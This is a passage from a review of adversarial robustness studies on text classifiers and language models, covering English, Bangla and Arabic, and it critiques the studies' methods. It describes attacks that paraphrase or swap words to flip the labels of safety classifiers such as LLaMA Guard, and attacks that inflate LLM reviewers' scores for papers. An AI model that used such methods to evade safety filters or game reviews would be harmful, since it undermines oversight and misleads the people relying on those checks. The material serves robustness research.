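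A more accurate model is not necessarily more robust. In Yoo and Qi's tests, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all four test sets, but TextFooler fooled it more often than BERT on three of them. On IMDB, for instance, it fooled RoBERTa on 95.2% of texts and BERT on 85.0%. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report the opposite in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. In their tests, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK never succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a language model that Google released in 2022, while TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%. An accuracy of 48% before the attack suggests that their BERT was poorly trained, and a success rate of zero is hard to reconcile with the other results for RoBERTa, so a fault in the test setup seems more likely than perfect robustness.

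*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares classifiers of different sizes from two language model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Larger versions were not reliably more robust, and on one task, size made no difference. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the text. This string is usually gibberish, so the finding is only indirect evidence about edits that preserve meaning.

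*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrases the inputs of six language models that their developers trained to label texts as safe or unsafe, and counts how often the label changes. Ordinary rephrasing can cause these failures, since no attack searched for the wording most likely to change the label. The table groups the texts by the model's original label.

| Classifier | Size in parameters | Confidently unsafe | Uncertain | Confidently safe |
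|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The larger model changed its "unsafe" verdicts less often in two families and more often in the third. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some groups contained very few texts, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The gap between the last column and the other two is much larger than the differences between models. If most of the texts were clearly safe, a single average would hide this gap, which is another reason to report results for each label separately.

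### Language models that classify from a prompt

A prompted model usually answers in words, without a confidence score for each label. *Confidence Elicitation* therefore prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the answer to guide a word-replacement attack. The paper compares this attack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which need only the label. A tester who uses stated confidences should first check that they respond to small edits, because the search can't use them to choose between edits if the model always reports 90% confidence.

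Sultana and colleagues rewrote texts to fool GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two models from 2024. The same rewrites also fooled models that weren't used in the attack. The method was designed to work whatever prompt the developer uses to describe the task, so a developer can't assume that changing the prompt will fix the problem.

Word replacement also affects language models that score text. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks meant to raise the scores that language models gave to scientific papers. TextFooler had the highest success rate, up to 95% against GPT-4o, and Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more robust. These rates are not comparable with success rates against a classifier, because a score can change without crossing a boundary between two labels. A synonym that makes a paper sound stronger may also justify a slightly higher score.

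Tests on models from 2025 mostly concern question answering. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrases short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA.

| Model | Released | Correct in the original wording | Correct in every paraphrase | Correct answers that paraphrasing made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 19.8% | 7.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 15.7% | 8.4% | 16.6% |
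| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-4.1 was much steadier than GPT-4o, but the last column understates what an attacker could do by choosing the worst paraphrase. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording and only 25.0% correctly in every paraphrase, so at least 35% of its correct answers failed in at least one paraphrase. For GPT-4o, the figure is at least 62%.

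*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that reword a question about a passage until the model's answer no longer agrees with the passage. The attacks worked on GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both released in 2025. Larger Llama models answered the original questions more accurately, but attack success rates did not generally fall as model size increased.

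Choosing from a fixed list of answers is closer to classification. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice science questions after paraphrasing. The largest loss was on the easier of two question sets. Some wrong answers also became correct after paraphrasing, so more answers changed than the fall in accuracy suggests.

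These results show that models from 2025 still depended on wording, but they don't measure a classifier's failure rate. Recalling an obscure fact is harder than recognising a favourable review, and a model with low confidence in the fact may change its answer for almost any reason. Newer generations have also replaced all of these models.

No good basis exists yet for ranking prompted language models against BERT. SEP-Attack fooled BERT more often than it fooled three language models, but it had built its edits using models closely related to BERT. A fair comparison would run a separate search against each model under the same conditions. The tester should also submit each unaltered text several times, since a prompted model may give the same text different labels. If 3% of labels change when the text hasn't, a 5% success rate is weak evidence that the edits fooled the model.

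### Bangla: no baseline without the defence

Most of the evidence so far is for English, which has large synonym databases, grammar checkers and good sentence encoders. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tested sentiment classifiers for Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers but few such tools. It compared three attacks of its own, which used paraphrasing, back-translation through English and word swaps, with TextFooler and BAE. The table shows the average success rates over five models and four datasets, after three kinds of adversarial training.

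| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on all the attacks works best, but the advantage is at most 4.5 points and they used a single seed. Their table also omits models without adversarial training, so it can't show whether the training helped at all. They say they are still running this comparison.

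Differences between the models are larger. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for several Indian languages, and on 58.6% and 64.2% against two models made specifically for Bangla. MuRIL was also the most robust under TextFooler, the paraphrase attack and back-translation. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that MuRIL was more robust because it has a larger vocabulary of word pieces, but they did not test this.

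Nobody checked the altered Bangla texts by hand on a large scale. The attacks relied on a multilingual sentence encoder with a minimum similarity of 0.7, which can be too low for very short comments. One of the published successes changed the meaning of the original, according to the paper. BAE's lead may therefore come partly from invalid examples.

### Arabic: paraphrases that all the models get wrong

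In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five classifiers that label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Three of their six attacks change characters. Of the other three, one replaces important words with BERT's predictions, one replaces linking words, and one paraphrases the whole tweet. The next table shows accuracy under these last three attacks, before and after adversarial training.

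| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Replaced words | Replaced linking words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% → 87% | 36% → 49% | 14% → 52% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% → 84% | 98% → 99% | 14% → 62% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 71% → 86% | 74% → 81% | 22% → 67% |
| mBERT | 87% | 48% → 71% | 83% → 86% | 28% → 61% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% → 78% | 55% → 76% | 11% → 48% |

The paraphrase results are hard to believe as a measure of robustness. All five models received the same paraphrases, which were not tailored to any of them. With two labels, random guessing would be right about half the time, but these models were right on only 11% to 28%, so they must have mostly given the same wrong label. The most likely explanations are that the paraphrases changed the sentiment or that the test set kept mainly the ones that had caused errors. A summariser wrote the paraphrases and may have left out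 the words that expressed the opinion. In the paper's example, it shortened a sentence saying that a friend is someone who comforts you in hard times to "the friend in hard times".

If many of these labels are wrong, the improvement after training is not reassuring, because the models may have learned to give altered texts labels that no longer fit. The word replacements raise similar doubts. Against MARBERT and XLM-T, they changed more than 80% of the text as measured by edit distance, and sentence-encoder similarity was only about 0.6. Alajmi and colleagues used automatic scores, not human ratings, to support their claim that the altered texts preserve meaning and grammar.

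### Richer word forms and the grammar constraint

In English, an attack can often keep a sentence grammatical by giving the new word the old one's ending, such as a plural "s". But an Arabic word can express tense, number and gender at once, and other words in the sentence have to agree with it. In the example about the friend, the attack replaced *sadiq* ("friend") with *rafiq* ("companion"). Both nouns are masculine, so the verb, *yuwasik* ("comforts you"), can stay the same. A feminine noun would need *tuwasik*, but a filter that compares only parts of speech would accept one with *yuwasik*.

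An attack in such a language therefore needs a tool that analyses and generates word forms, and it must also change any words whose forms depend on the replaced word. If one synonym forces changes to a verb and an adjective, the attack alters three words but makes only one substitution. A 10% limit on altered words would rule out many good edits in short texts, so the tester should report both counts.

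Arabic spelling creates a further problem because writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, called diacritics, and the same letters can form different words depending on the marks. One character attack cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2% by inserting diacritics. Adding the correct ones changes nothing for a reader, but a wrong one can produce another word. A high similarity score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a valid test should insert only the diacritics that belong to the intended word.

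Mixed spelling adds to these difficulties in Bangla tweets and comments, since people switch between Bangla and English and sometimes write Bangla in Latin letters. One paraphrase changed *pagol* ("mad") from Latin letters to Bangla script and made the sentence more formal. The meaning stayed the same, but the classifier's answer changed from negative to neutral. A spelling or grammar checker built for standard Bangla would probably rate the altered version above the original, so a rule that only rejects new errors would miss the change in style. Native readers who know how people write online should judge whether such a text still looks normal.
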